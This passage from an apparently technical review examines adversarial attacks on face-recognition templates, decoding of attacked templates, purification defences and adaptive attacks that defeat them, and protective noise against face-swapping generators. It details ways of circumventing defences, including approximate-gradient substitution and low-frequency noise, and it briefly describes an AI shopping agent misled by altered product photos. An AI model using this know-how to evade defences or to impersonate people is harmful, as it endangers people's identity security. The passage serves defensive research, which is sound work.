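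At FC7, the attack reduced the distance to the guide to an average of 12% of the original distance between source and guide. If the source and guide were face templates of length 1 at right angles to each other, the attacked template would end up about 10 degrees from the guide and at least 80 degrees from the source. In the earlier softmax example, a change of only 3 degrees flipped the label.

An attacked image's vector can be close to the guide's and still be unlike any natural image's, so the team compared the three nearest neighbours of the attacked image at FC7 with those of the guide. On Caffenet, the two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two members in 95%.

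They also tested whether the attacked vector was an inlier, a typical member of its neighbourhood. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, centred it on the guide, and calculated how probable the attacked vector was under it. The attacked vectors were about as probable as the guide's real neighbours. A second test, which compared the directions from each point to those neighbours, gave the same result without assuming any shape for the distribution.

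The team decoded several layers with Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search. Images decoded from the lower layers resembled the source and those from the higher layers resembled the guide, with the resemblance to the guide almost always beginning at the layer under attack. When the attack targeted C3, a layer much nearer the input than FC7, the image decoded from C3 was a mixture of the two. The paper shows decoded images for only six pairs, so the distance measurements, which cover more than 20,000 pairs at FC7, are the stronger evidence.

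The decoded guide is only one of the images that fit the vector. The vector actually came from the source image with faint noise added, and the pixel search penalises that noise. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that networks trained to resist attack, unlike ordinary networks, give similar vectors to images with similar content. With an ordinary network, a decoded image shows a natural picture with a similar vector, but quite different pictures may have one too.

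When Sabour and colleagues attacked an untrained network with random orthonormal weights, the attack also cut the distance to the guide's vector to 12% of its original value. A small distance therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the guide. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, at least 80% of the distance remained, so an investigator who relied on the gradient at the clean photograph would badly underestimate the attack.

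### The Deep Face Decoder's adversarial test

Križaj and colleagues tried something similar on a face in 2024, but with label attacks. They started from a photograph of "A. Carr" and added noise designed to make a classifier name the person as "T. Maze". They used targeted FGSM, targeted Carlini-Wagner and an iterative version of each, all of which use the softmax output. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on 8,631 people supplied the names and probabilities. The team computed VGG-16 and ResNet-50 templates from each attacked photograph and decoded them with the decoder's four variants, producing 16 images.

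The decoded images mostly kept A. Carr's identity. The classifier named A. Carr more often for decoded images than for the attacked photographs themselves, especially when the images were decoded from VGG templates. Images decoded from ResNet templates gave less consistent results. The classifier named A. Carr for some of them and a third person for others, and the images showed some characteristics of the target's gender. Using a white-box or a black-box decoder made no significant difference.

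The team concluded that the attacks had little effect on the templates and mostly caused wrong predictions at the softmax layer. If so, a system that compares templates should be less affected by such noise than a classifier.

They also ran a larger test on LFW, using pairs of photographs of the same person. They attacked one photograph in each pair with FGSM and plotted the share of pairs that still matched at different false-accept rates. The attack lowered this share significantly. Replacing an unattacked photograph with its decoded version reduced accuracy only slightly. The attack did considerably less damage when the team decoded the attacked photographs before matching than when they matched them directly. The preprint presents these results as curves and gives no figures for them in the text.

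It also leaves out details that affect the interpretation. It gives no perturbation budget, so readers can't compare the noise with the 10/255 limit in the object experiment, and it doesn't name the network that supplied the gradients. It shows only one source-target pair, which may have been unusually easy or hard.

The most important missing detail is which network the noise was built on. The obvious candidate is the ResNet-50 classifier that supplied the names. If so, the VGG templates came from noise built on a different network, and label attacks often transfer poorly, as Zhong and Deng found. The images decoded from VGG templates could then show A. Carr because the noise had failed to transfer, and the comparison would not show how VGG-16 responds to noise built on VGG-16.

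The names given to decoded images also need a baseline, because a decoder can change the predicted class without any attack. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) decoded images from the 1,000 class scores of an object classifier and ran them through the same classifier. The classifier gave the right class to only 49.3% of the images decoded from photographs it had classified correctly. A face classifier with 8,631 possible names may well give a third person's name to a slightly distorted picture of A. Carr. The name it gives to the image decoded from the clean photograph would show whether the attack contributed to the error.

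### Does the noise act mostly at the softmax layer?

The conclusion is plausible for label attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, as Carlini-Wagner usually does. If such an attack rotated A. Carr's template by only a few degrees, the decoded image would still look like A. Carr.

But the LFW curves are evidence against the general conclusion that the noise acts mainly on the softmax layer. Template matching doesn't use that layer, so such noise would hardly affect matching, yet FGSM significantly reduced matching performance. In the LOTS experiment, template matching was also easier to attack than a classifier.

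Massoli and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing label attacks and feature attacks on the same face network. For each attacked photograph, they measured the distance between its template and the average template of the person it now passed for. This distance was larger after label attacks than after feature attacks. A label attack can therefore change the name while leaving the template far from the new person's usual templates, as Križaj and colleagues supposed.

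The same study shows that label attacks can move the template far enough to prevent a match. The table gives the share of photographs that failed to match another photograph of the same person. All the attacks in the table targeted a chosen person.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner label attack | 4.0% | 17.1% |
| Feature attack, limit of 5 | 5.4% | 18.9% |
| Feature attack, limit of 7 | 4.3% | 22.9% |
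| Feature attack, limit of 10 | 4.3% | 26.2% |

The label attack made about one photograph in eight stop matching its owner, almost as many as the weakest feature attack did. About five in six still matched. When the Carlini-Wagner attack could aim for any wrong person, the share of failures rose only from 4.0% to 6.2%, which is much closer to what would happen if the attack affected only the softmax layer. How far a label attack moves the template seems to depend a lot on the attack and its settings. When Dong and colleagues used label attacks on object images, the images also moved away from their own class before the softmax layer.

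In the LFW curves, decoding an attacked photograph made it match the person pictured better, although the decoder received only the attacked template. The decoder could not have restored information that the template had lost, so the template must still have contained enough of that person's identity for the decoder to reproduce it, even when direct matching failed.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attacked template has a component of 0.25 in the direction of the clean template and 0.97 in directions that ordinary photographs hardly use. The cosine similarity is 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, which fails a threshold of 0.31. Training a decoder only on ordinary photographs doesn't require it to respond to those other directions. If its output depends mainly on the component in the clean template's direction, the decoded image hardly changes. It still shows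 the source's face, and its template can match the source again.

This explanation assumes that the attack, the decoder and the matching all used templates from the same network, which the preprint doesn't specify either. If the decoder's templates came from a different network, and the noise didn't transfer to it, those templates were almost clean and the decoded images need no special explanation.

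### Why the two experiments gave different pictures

The best evidence for reconciling the two results comes from the older experiment, because Sabour and colleagues also ran label attacks on Caffenet. For each layer, they divided the number of units active (above zero) for both the source and the attacked image by the number active for at least one of them.

| Layer, from input to output | Overlap with the source, feature attack | Overlap with the source, label attack |
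|---|---|---|
| C1 | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The label attack preserved more of the source's activity at every layer, so a decoder working from FC7 would have had more of the source to draw on. Even so, a 39% overlap means a large change. The paper doesn't report the overlap between two ordinary images of the same class, so it's hard to tell how much of that change is unusual.

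After a feature attack, the vector lay among the guide's natural neighbours, but after a label attack it was not close even to its nearest natural neighbour, and the distribution fitted around that neighbour described it poorly. This is consistent with the label attack's objective, which only requires raising one class score above the others and does not reward a vector that looks like a real photograph's.

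Direction may be another source of error with face classifiers, because a softmax network's weight column for a person can point well away from that person's templates. The ResNet-50 in the A. Carr test was trained with a softmax loss, so its templates could have moved a fair distance towards T. Maze's column without becoming similar to the templates of T. Maze's photographs.

The two results are compatible. A feature attack that runs until the distance stops falling brings the vector close to the target's, in a region the decoder can handle, so the decoded image shows the target. A label attack can stop much earlier or end in an unusual region, and the decoder then tends to draw the source or an unclear face. A single-step feature attack may not produce the target, since Sabour and colleagues' one-step versions fitted the guide's neighbourhood less well than the optimised ones.

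It would be too strong to call this proven, because the experiments also differ in subject matter, network, decoder and probably noise strength.

Teterwak and colleagues attacked object photographs with FGSM, decoded the class scores with a generative adversarial network, and found that this label attack could change the decoded picture. With an ordinary ResNet-152, the decoded image of a fire engine changed so much in colour and shape that it no longer looked like one. With a ResNet-152 trained to resist attack, shapes and other visual elements stayed largely intact even though the label was wrong. The attack was built to change the class scores, so its effect is more likely to be visible in images decoded from those scores than in images decoded from a template. Still, both networks faced the same attack, so the type of attack can't be the only thing that determines the picture.

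### What each kind of picture could mean

If an investigator alters Ana's photograph to move its template toward a chosen target's, the image decoded from that template might show Ana, the target, a mixture of the two, a third person or a damaged face. Each result has more than one possible cause, and the investigator can use the cosine similarities recorded before decoding to help tell the causes apart.

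A decoded image that looks like Ana is the easiest to misread because it has three possible explanations. Her template may have hardly moved. It may have turned just far enough to match a stranger, with the decoder too coarse to show the change. Or it may have moved a long way in directions that don't affect the decoder's output, as in the calculation above. Only the first explanation supports the idea that the noise acted mainly on the classifier. In the third case, a face-recognition system would reject Ana even though the decoded image looks like her.

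A clear image of the target is much stronger evidence, because a regression decoder receives only the template and has no other source for that particular face. But the likeness has to be specific to the target. Longer hair or a change of apparent gender would fit thousands of people, so viewers should be able to pick the target from a line-up of similar faces.

The ResNet images of A. Carr do not meet that standard. They hint at the target's gender, which could mean that the template moved towards T. Maze or towards features common to many people of that gender. The decoder could also have introduced the change, since it reproduces photographs less accurately from ResNet templates. Repeating the attack with other targets of both genders would help to separate the first two explanations, and the image decoded from the clean photograph's template would test the third.

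A decoded image that looks like a mixture of two people may mean that the template lies between theirs and could match both. The object experiment gives some support for this reading, because attacks on low layers covered only part of the distance. At the second convolutional layer, with a limit of 10, about two thirds of the distance remained. However, a regression decoder can also produce an apparent blend by averaging, even when the template is close to neither person's.

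If the decoded image shows a third person's face, the template may have moved away from Ana's without reaching the target's. This would be normal for a dodging attack, but in an impersonation attack it suggests that much of the movement went in an unintended direction. Before naming the third person, the investigator should compare the attacked template with templates from that person's real photographs. A classifier's label is weak evidence because the classifier has to choose one of its names for any picture.

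A template can still contain a person's identity when the image decoded from it is damaged. Križaj and colleagues showed this with rotated photographs. When they rotated a face by more than 30 degrees, the decoded image was virtually unrecognisable. They then used training photographs to fit a linear map from the templates of rotated faces to those of upright ones. After they applied the map, the decoder produced recognisable upright faces. The map was fitted to other photographs, so it couldn't have supplied the person's identity, which must already have been in the template.

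Their tests on shifted faces support the same conclusion. Images decoded from the VGG templates of shifted faces showed little of the person's identity. Yet in a matching test on LFW at a FAR of one in a thousand, shifting one photograph in each pair sideways by 20% of the face box lowered the share of accepted pairs only from 79.2% to 76.4%. The decoded images and the matching test may have used shifts of different sizes, but the contrast is still large.

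The decoder can produce a damaged image even when the classification is unchanged. Teterwak and colleagues added the same constant to every class score, which does not change the softmax probabilities. For the ordinary ResNet-152, large negative constants removed content from the decoded images. A damaged face is therefore best taken as a sign of an unusual template. The template's length and its similarity to the templates of other photographs are a better guide to how much identity remains.

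### Decoded feature attacks on faces

Rosberg and colleagues have since decoded face templates after feature attacks. They mainly studied whether noise could make a de-identification system, which replaces a person's face with a synthetic one, reveal the original identity. They attacked photographs using template distances on several face networks, with 50 gradient steps per attack, and used a tool called DeepFaceDecoder to draw faces from the ArcFace templates. The decoded faces changed after the attacks, after de-identification and after the two combined. In the examples where the original identity leaked, it was easier to see in the decoded template than in the synthetic face.

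These pictures are useful evidence that feature attacks can visibly change a decoded face. They don't show whether a targeted attack would make the target's face appear, because these attacks did not aim at a chosen person. The pictures were also selected as examples of success and failure, so they don't show how often each occurs. At a FAR of one in ten thousand, with noise built on CosFace, ArcFace matched the de-identified face to its owner in 23.7% of cases for one of the three attacks illustrated and in 0.1% for another.

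No published face experiment appears to directly repeat the one on objects, with a chosen target, a feature attack run until it stops improving, and decoded images from many pairs. The attack should be feasible, since Zhong and Deng's feature attacks rarely failed. An investigator could run a feature attack and a label attack on the same photographs, with the same network and budget, and decode both sets with one decoder. If the target appeared in the decoded images only after the feature attacks, the difference in objective would be the likely cause. If both sets of images still looked like the source even though the feature-attacked templates matched the target, the decoder would be the more likely explanation.

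## Checking whether the image reflects the template or the decoder

A decoder trained only on clean photographs usually outputs an ordinary-looking face, even when its input is unlike any template in its training data. So if an image decoded from an attacked template shows Ana's face, that doesn't prove the template stayed close to hers. The investigator needs to measure how close it is.

### How a damaged template can give an ordinary face

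Tangari, Keskar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations*, define template inversion as a search for the most probable face that has the given template:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;p(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=a$$

Here $a$ is the template, $f$ is the recognition network and $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ among face photographs. Only the condition $f(x)=a$ comes from the template under study, while the probabilities come from the decoder's training photographs. Ana's attacked photograph is extremely improbable among clean photographs, so the search ranks any clean face with the same template above it, even if that face is someone else's.

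A trained decoder follows this formula only loosely. It computes its image in one pass, with no step to test whether the image has the template $a$. Its training covers the templates of clean faces and does little to determine its output for other templates. Križaj and colleagues, for example, found that their decoders added glasses to faces whose eyes were hidden behind a plain block.

Suppose the source template $s$ and the target template $t$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and the attacked template $a$ has a cosine of 0.5 with $s$ and 0.4 with $t$. Then

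$$a=0.5\,s+0.4\,t+r,\qquad \|r\|=\sqrt{1-0.25-0.16}\approx0.77$$

The remainder $r$ belongs to neither person and is longer than either of the other parts. If the decoder drops it, only $0.5s+0.4t$ is left, which becomes $0.78s+0.62t$ when scaled back to length 1. The decoder then draws the face for a template whose similarity to Ana's is 0.78, although the attacked template's similarity to hers is 0.5.

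Reversing the sign of the remainder changes the template from $0.5s+0.4t+r$ to $0.5s+0.4t-r$. The two templates have a cosine of 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18, so a recognition system would treat them as different people. A decoder that drops the remainder would produce the same face for both. A decoder could also render the remainder incorrectly, perhaps as a beard or ten extra years of age, adding a change unrelated to either person.

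Ordinary photographs of one person can also leave large remainders, so it is important to check whether $r$ lies in directions along which the templates of ordinary photographs vary. One way is to compute the main directions of variation among several thousand clean templates and measure how much of $r$ they cover. The same measurement on ordinary photographs of Ana gives the baseline.

Križaj and colleagues found that their decoders produced poor faces from the VGG templates of shifted photographs. They considered a related objection, that the decoders might be at fault because they were trained only on aligned faces. They replied that the decoders for ResNet templates had the same training and still produced reasonable faces from shifted photographs. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a shift changes ResNet templates less, so those decoders may never have received an unusual template.

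Their matching results suggest that the objection is partly right. Shifting one photograph in each pair hardly reduced the share of VGG pairs that matched, as the previous section described, but shrinking the face to half its size cut the share from 79.2% to 31.4%. The decoded images were poor in both cases, even though shifting caused only a small loss of identity and shrinking caused a large one.

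### Five controls

The simplest control is to add random noise of the same size as the attack. Another is to flip the attack's noise upside down, which keeps its strength and grain but means it no longer lines up with the face. In either case, the template should hardly change, and the decoded image should look like the one from the clean photograph. If the decoded image changes as much as it did under the attack, the network or the decoder is sensitive to grain itself, and the image gives no information about the attack.

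Random pixel noise moves the template too little to test how the decoder handles a large movement. To test that, the investigator can turn the clean template by the same angle as the attack did, but in a random direction $u$. In the example, this gives $0.5s+0.87u$. If the decoder still draws Ana, it would probably draw her from almost any template that contains half of hers, so her face in the image decoded from the attacked template is very weak evidence that the template was unharmed. If it draws a stranger or a damaged face, it does respond to movements of this size, and Ana's face in the attacked template's image is stronger evidence.

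The next control is to decode points on the path between the source and target templates, using the mixtures described earlier for choosing a decoder. The decoded images show at what angle Ana's face turns into the target's. In the example, removing the remainder from the attacked template leaves the point on the path 39 degrees from Ana. The investigator can compare the image decoded from that point with the one decoded from the full attacked template. Any difference shows how the remainder affects the decoded image. If the two look the same, the remainder has no visible effect.

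To measure this, the investigator feeds the decoded image back into the attacked network and compares the new template with $a$, $s$ and $t$. Suppose the decoder drops the remainder but is otherwise perfect. The re-encoded template then has a cosine of 0.64 with $a$, which would pass any of the verification thresholds quoted so far, even though 59% of the template by squared length is gone. It is also within the range of 0.60 to 0.82 that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reported for six faces decoded from clean templates. A match between the decoded image and its own template is therefore too weak a test. The similarity to Ana is more informative because it rises from 0.50 before decoding to 0.78 afterwards, which means that the decoder moved the face back towards her.

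A second recognition network that was not used in the attack or in training the decoder should then compare the decoded image with ordinary photographs of both people. If both networks recognise the target, the likeness is probably real. If only the attacked network does, the decoded image may contain adversarial noise of its own, a particular risk with search-based decoders. If both recognise Ana even though the attacked template matched the target, the decoder probably caused the mismatch. Each similarity score should be compared with the score for the image decoded from the clean photograph's template.

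The fourth control is a second decoder of a different type. Agreement between decoders with the same design and training set shows little, because they may make the same errors. A regression decoder and a pixel search are a better pair because the search uses no example faces. If the regression decoder produces an image of Ana and the search produces an image of the target, the regression decoder has probably failed to use part of the template. If both produce an image of Ana, the result is less likely to be due to a quirk of one training set. But both methods tend to produce clean-looking images, so their agreement can't replace re-encoding.

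Finally, the investigator should repeat everything on many randomly chosen pairs and score the results numerically. A suitable score is the decoded image's similarity to the target minus its similarity to the source, measured by the independent network. If the target doesn't appear when a single random pair is tested, it could still appear in up to 95% of pairs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing a hundred such pairs without the target appearing would lower that limit to about 3%.

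Published experiments have used only some of these controls.

| Control | Published use |
|---|---|
| Random noise of equal size | Proposed; Križaj and colleagues did not report it for their attacks |
| Path from source to target | Proposed; Križaj and colleagues decoded averages of one person's templates, but no path between two people |
| Re-encoding | Tangari and colleagues, without adversarial noise; Križaj and colleagues, with a classifier and in matching tests |
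| Second family of decoder | Proposed; Križaj and colleagues compared four variants of one design |
| Many pairs with numerical scores | Križaj and colleagues, for matching after FGSM; their named pictures show one pair |

Tangari and colleagues used re-encoding on a larger scale, inverting templates from ten networks for faces and fingerprints. With the most favourable network, 92% of the reconstructions passed one-to-one verification. A classifier identified the person correctly in up to 73% of cases, compared with 0.3% by chance. These tests measure whether a reconstruction works as a forgery, not whether a decoder would reveal a change made by an attack.

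### Redrawing the face as a defence

If a decoder tends to draw the source, it might protect a recognition system. Križaj and colleagues suggested this because their classifier identified A. Carr more often after decoding, and then supported the idea with their matching curves for FGSM. Most defences of this kind, known as purification, start from the photograph instead of the template. A network redraws the photograph, ideally without the noise, and the recognition network computes the template from the new version.

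In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) built such a system to counter dodging attacks. A detector first checks whether a photograph contains adversarial noise. If it does, a second network estimates the noise and subtracts it. They trained both alongside a third network that continually generated new attacks on FaceNet, then tested the system on ArcFace.

The test used 484,514 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, each pair showing the same person, and applied six kinds of attack to one photograph in each pair. The table gives the true-accept rate, the share of these pairs that matched, at a false-accept rate of one in a thousand.

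| Defence | Clean pairs, % | Attacked pairs, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 34.27 |
| MagNet, an autoencoder | 94.47 | 38.32 |
| DefenseGAN, a generative network | 96.78 | 39.21 |
| Feature Distillation, JPEG compression | 94.64 | 41.77 |
| A-VAE, a variational autoencoder | 93.71 | 51.99 |
| NRP, an autoencoder | 97.54 | 61.44 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 | 77.46 |

The clean column shows that redrawing photographs can make the system wrongly reject more genuine pairs. Without a defence, it rejected about 2 in a thousand. With the five older purifiers, it rejected between 25 and 63. FaceGuard avoided this increase because it redraws only the photographs its detector flags, and the detector wrongly flagged only 28 of 9,164 real photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz give the same reason for purifying only suspicious images. The attacked column averages results from attacks of very different strength.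 Without a defence, between 0.17% and 70.05% of pairs still matched, depending on the attack.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) tests a faster method against impersonation attacks. The method adds random noise to a compressed version of the photograph, then removes the noise in one step with a diffusion model, using a map of the photograph's edges to preserve its shapes. The test used 1,000 celebrity photographs and targeted PGD with a budget of 4/255. The figures are percentages of attacked photographs that did not match the target.

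| Defence | ArcFace | FaceNet | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gaussian blur | 2.8 | 51.4 | 2.8 |
| JPEG-based defence | 17.3 | 84.1 | 27.6 |
| One-step diffusion | 86.8 | 97.8 | 84.9 |

This is a large improvement, but the measure is lenient. A photograph counts as defended when its similarity to the target falls below the threshold, even if it still doesn't match the person in it. A defence that turned every photograph into a grey square would probably score close to 100%. The team measured purification's effect on clean images only for ImageNet, where it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.55% to 77.63%.

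A successful purifier does not necessarily recover the original photograph. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small local changes and found that they mostly smooth or redirect the noise and rarely restore the clean response. An investigator who purifies a photograph before computing its template should therefore record the template's similarity to both the owner and the target.

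Filtering or purification can also undo the noise that people add to their portraits for protection. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that after either step, an image generator could again learn to reproduce the person's face.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks in the FaceGuard table targeted only ArcFace, not the detector or the purifier. An attacker who knows about a defence can mount an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in the optimisation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which had been published at leading conferences. Almost all had already gone through some adaptive test, but often that test had reused an attack designed for another defence.

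Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. They recommend keeping the attack simple and, where possible, aiming it at the whole system, including any preprocessing of the image. If a step has no usable gradient, as with JPEG compression, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a simple function, often one that changes nothing, when computing the gradient. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs. Tramèr and colleagues found that feature attacks like those of Sabour and colleagues get past many detectors, because the attacked image produces internal features like those of a natural image. A system like FaceGuard, which relies on its detector to decide what to purify, needs testing against such attacks.

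Diffusion purifiers have had the most thorough re-examination. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure mixes the photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_\tau=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

and a diffusion model then removes the noise in many steps. A smaller $\bar\alpha$ drowns more of the attack but also more of the picture. In *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

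Computing the exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether these approximations were strong enough. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found and corrected errors even in later code meant to compute exact gradients. The next table gives their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects. The defence fails under the strict rule if the classifier is wrong on any of ten purified copies, and under majority vote if it is wrong on most of them.

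| Attack | Accuracy, strict rule, % | Accuracy, majority vote, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06 | 91.02 |
| Approximate gradient (identity substituted for the purifier) | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Corrected full gradient | 17.19 | 39.45 |

The approximation makes the defence look much stronger than it is, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so treating them as if they did nothing gives a usable gradient, but a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to a clean image. Kassis and colleagues also argue that the full-gradient attack works by steering the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier produces images that the classifier gets wrong.

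They then built smooth, low-frequency noise and limited it by a measure of visible difference instead of a pixel budget. This noise reduced the same classifier's majority-vote accuracy to 3.13%, even with 128 purified copies. The result matches Parlayıcı and colleagues' finding that coarse noise survives resampling better than fine-grained noise. MimicDiffusion, a newer defence, had a reported accuracy of 92.67% under attack, but this fell to 2.73% under the strict rule once the team computed the defence's gradients properly.

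The strict rule is reasonable for a login system, where a rejected attacker can try again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *DiffHammer* that testing one purified copy underestimates this risk. If each random purification lets an attack through 10% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Such tests require a lot of computation, which partly explains their small samples. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a diffusion purifier processed 16 images a day on one A100 processor, even though the purifier used only nine steps. The purifier's worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, measured accuracy under adaptive attack on 512 images and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs.

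In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) made one of the most careful recent comparisons of a diffusion purifier with JPEG compression, though not on faces. An AI agent had to choose a product on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255. Both defences were set so that each lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of 60 pages with the purifier and 40.0% with JPEG. When the attacker did know, the figures fell to 57.5% and 8.3%.

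A stronger purifier setting kept accuracy at 80.8% against the informed attacker but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points. Some defences therefore still help under adaptive attack. The team calls these figures upper bounds because a better attack might lower them. To check that their attacks weren't too weak, they ran the optimisation for three times as long and checked that accuracy didn't rise when the noise budget grew.

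The same kind of test is straightforward to set up for a face decoder $D$. The protected system computes a template, decodes it and computes a second template from the decoded image. To impersonate a person with template $v$, an informed attacker would solve

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f\big(D(f(x+\delta))\big)-v\big\|^2$$

Both networks have usable gradients, so PGD can optimise this directly. Križaj and colleagues tested their suggested defence with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on a softmax layer, but did not report an attack through the decoder. An ordinary feature attack might be enough to defeat the defence. In the worked example, dropping the remainder helps against dodging by raising the similarity to Ana from 0.50 to 0.78. It also makes impersonation easier, because the similarity to the target rises from 0.40 to 0.62.

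## Attacked templates inside face-swapping and portrait generators

Face-swapping programs and many portrait generators contain a template inverter. One network computes a template from a photograph, and another draws a face from that template. When the photograph is perturbed, the output therefore shows the altered template at much higher image quality than the Deep Face Decoder offers. Most researchers who run this experiment want to stop people from making fake pictures of others, so they report whether the output still shows the original person and say less about whom it shows instead.

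### What a generator takes from the photograph

A face swapper takes the identity from Ana's photograph, and the pose, expression, lighting and background from a photograph of somebody else. Papers call the second picture the "target". That word already means the person an attack tries to match, so "recipient photograph" is clearer here. The output is

$$y=G\big(f(x),\,r\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the template of Ana's photograph $x$, and $r$ is the recipient photograph. According to *ID-Eraser* (2026), almost all recent swappers have a separate module for extracting identity. If Ana's photograph has no other route into the generator, any change in the output after an attack must come from the template.

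Portrait generators place a person in a new scene, usually described by a text prompt, and they differ more in what they use.

| Generator | What it takes from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Most face swappers | Template, often from ArcFace |
| InstantID | ArcFace template and the positions of facial landmarks |
| IP-Adapter, PhotoMaker | Features from CLIP |
| DreamBooth | Image latents, used to retrain the generator |

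CLIP is a general image network trained to match pictures with captions. Its features also describe hair, clothing and background, so they are not a face template. DreamBooth doesn't compute a template either. The user fine-tunes a diffusion model on a few photographs of one person, each compressed by an autoencoder into a smaller grid of numbers called latents. Noise that ruins a DreamBooth portrait may therefore have no effect on face recognition.

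### IDProtector: ArcFace and CLIP attacked together

In *IDProtector*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked both kinds of feature with one noise pattern. Running PGD on their objective took over an hour per photograph, so they trained a network to produce the noise in a single pass of 0.17 seconds. This noise encoder takes the photograph at 224 by 224 pixels and a mask marking the face. They then enlarge the pattern and add it to the original photograph, with a budget of 9/255.

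The main part of the training loss is a weighted sum over four generators:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_i \alpha_i\cos(e_i,e_i')$$

Here $e_i$ stands for the features that generator $i$ uses from the clean photograph, and $e_i'$ for those from the altered one. These features are the ArcFace template of the aligned face for InstantID, CLIP's output for IP-Adapter and PhotoMaker, and the output of an inner CLIP layer for IP-Adapter-Plus. The team chose these points so that every path from the photograph to a generator passes through at least one of them.

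The table shows the average ArcFace similarity between the clean CelebA photograph and the generated face. The last column gives the share of outputs in which a detector found any face after the PGD attack, with the share for clean photographs in brackets.

| Generator | Clean photograph | IDProtector | PGD, same objective | Face found after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID (ArcFace) | 0.775 | 0.231 | −0.166 | 99.6% (99.6%) |
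| IP-Adapter (CLIP) | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 84.4% (100%) |
| IP-Adapter-Plus (CLIP) | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 91.2% (100%) |
| PhotoMaker (CLIP) | 0.265 | 0.123 | 0.094 | 11.2% (66.4%) |

The InstantID row is the most useful for studying templates. After the PGD attack, nearly every output still contained a detectable face, and an automatic quality score fell only from 0.774 to 0.721. But the similarity to Ana was −0.166, an angle of about 100 degrees, so the generated face resembled her less than a typical stranger's would. This is good evidence that an altered ArcFace template can produce a coherent face of a different person.

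IDProtector's noise is faster to generate but had a weaker effect. The average similarity of 0.231 is just below the ArcFace threshold of 0.24 quoted earlier for a FAR of one in a thousand. If that threshold roughly applies to the ArcFace version used here, many individual portraits would still have matched.

The CLIP rows provide much less evidence about identity. IP-Adapter's portraits had an average similarity of only 0.176 before any attack, too low for a match. PhotoMaker's PGD result mostly reflects damage to the images, because the detector found a face in only one output in nine, and the similarity of 0.094 covers only those outputs. Song and colleagues also report that some altered faces no longer had a recognisable gender, and that InstantID generated a man from a woman's protected photograph. As with the ResNet images of A. Carr, a change of apparent gender doesn't identify a particular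 person.

IDProtector's InstantID result was almost the same on a second dataset, VGG Face, at 0.232. The PGD results on VGG Face may be unreliable, because the published similarities for three of the four generators are identical to those of a competing method in the row above, which looks like a copying error.

### Noise built only on recognition networks

If a swapper passes on whatever template it receives, an attacker shouldn't need the swapper. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tested this with an attack called AIR in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2025; version with a full appendix, June 2026). AIR minimises the similarity between the clean and altered templates on eight ArcFace networks. It changes the photograph by adding noise of up to about 5/255 and by altering the direction of the light on the face with a relighting network.

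The team used 1,000 photographs and tested the attack on five face swappers they had not used to build it. They used another ArcFace network to measure the similarity between each clean photograph and the swapped face. They also ranked all 1,000 people by similarity to the swapped face, with rank 0 meaning the most similar.

| Swapper | Unaltered | Noise only | Relighting only | Both | Average rank of the right person, both |
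|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 0.452 | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.168 | 96 |
| SimSwap | 0.492 | 0.354 | 0.273 | 0.191 | 82 |
| FaceShifter | 0.458 | 0.286 | 0.269 | 0.159 | 104 |
| DiffSwap | 0.294 | 0.163 | 0.209 | 0.101 | 194 |
| DiffFace | 0.458 | 0.276 | 0.310 | 0.116 | 190 |

The unaltered DiffFace figure is doubtful. It is identical to FaceShifter's, and several nearly ineffective attacks left DiffFace at about 0.54.

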